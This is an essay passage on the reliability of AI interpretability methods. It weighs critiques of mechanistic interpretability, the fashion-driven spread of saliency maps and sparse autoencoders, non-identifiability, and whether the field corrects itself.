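Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A short list of rules, or a network as small as the two-pixel example, is its own description, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, agree that such models are preferable when feasible, but say that nobody knows how to build large language models and many other modern systems this way. Google DeepMind also sees some progress, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Rudin's advice is therefore most useful for problems such as credit scoring, where a simple model may be accurate enough.

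Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules. They doubt that anyone could summarise a model whose weights can fill terabytes in a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They list failures from feature visualisation to sparse autoencoders and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months finding which parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, were involved in one task, and the explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

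Their argument about compression is strong against anyone who promises a complete, short account of a large model, but weaker against narrower aims. For example, a short explanation of why a model answered some English prompts in Russian can still lead researchers to the faulty training data.

They prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop for studying and altering patterns of activity across many units. These methods have worked well in practice, and Anthropic used a similar idea when it subtracted a direction from Sonnet 4.5. But a claim that some pattern represents honesty needs the same controls as a claim about a single unit.

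### Why the sequence keeps recurring

Leavitt and Morcos emphasise the appeal of pictures, which helps explain why saliency maps caught on, even those that mostly traced edges. But sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders also caught on, and their main outputs are words, so the appeal must extend to anything that sounds like what a person expected.

Mistakes survive because ground truth is lacking, but many of the decisive tests didn't need it. One such test, replacing a network's weights with random numbers, was already possible in 2013.

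Habit and fashion may explain why researchers didn't run these tests sooner. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of 34 people had chosen an explanation method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 partly because it was popular. Only 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Most of the papers the team examined proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The AxBench creator describes a period from about May 2024 to March 2025 when many people treated interpretability and sparse autoencoders as the same thing. Outsiders' criticism had little effect until prominent supporters of the method voiced doubts.

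*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that these failures share a root cause, non-identifiability, which means that several explanations fit the evidence equally well. This accounts well for rival circuits and for dictionaries that change with the random seed, and it predicts that better methods will still have problems if researchers use them to answer the same questions. It is less convincing as an account of every failure, because some did not depend on a choice between equally good explanations. Guided backpropagation failed because its backward rule discards the signals that distinguish one category from another, which one simple experiment was enough to show. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary classifiers on tasks with known answers.

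These accounts are mostly compatible. Researchers accept a method because its outputs are attractive, and its faults stay hidden because there are no known correct explanations to check it against. The method then becomes fashionable and spreads before anyone has looked for its faults. Non-identifiability matters most later, when a more carefully designed method has fixed the obvious faults but several explanations still fit the evidence.

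### Is this just how science works?

The same record can also look fairly healthy. Leavitt and Morcos note that some researchers who found faults in saliency methods used their findings to design better ones, in which others then found new faults. They say this shows how important iteration and replication are. In neuroscience, too, researchers responded to criticism with new methods and stricter standards. Studies after the dead salmon scan had found that common statistical procedures produced too many false positives, and that different teams could reach different conclusions from the same brain scans.

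Interpretability researchers have learned in some of the same ways. About five years passed between the first gradient saliency maps for deep networks and the randomisation tests, but natural language autoencoders faced damaging control experiments within months, and several of the critics had helped develop the method. Researchers also know why some older methods failed, which helps them avoid repeating the same faults in new ones.

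Moshkovitz and colleagues are less reassured. They argue that deep learning could advance by trial and error, long before anyone had a good theory of it, because its increasingly accurate predictions gave a clear signal of progress. Research on explanations, they say, has no such signal. This is true of faithfulness in general, but researchers have made measurable progress on narrower questions, such as finding planted secrets.

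Groups that develop new methods for language models now often include random controls and simple baselines, but many scientists who apply the older methods don't. For example, most of the genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed relied on a single explanation method.
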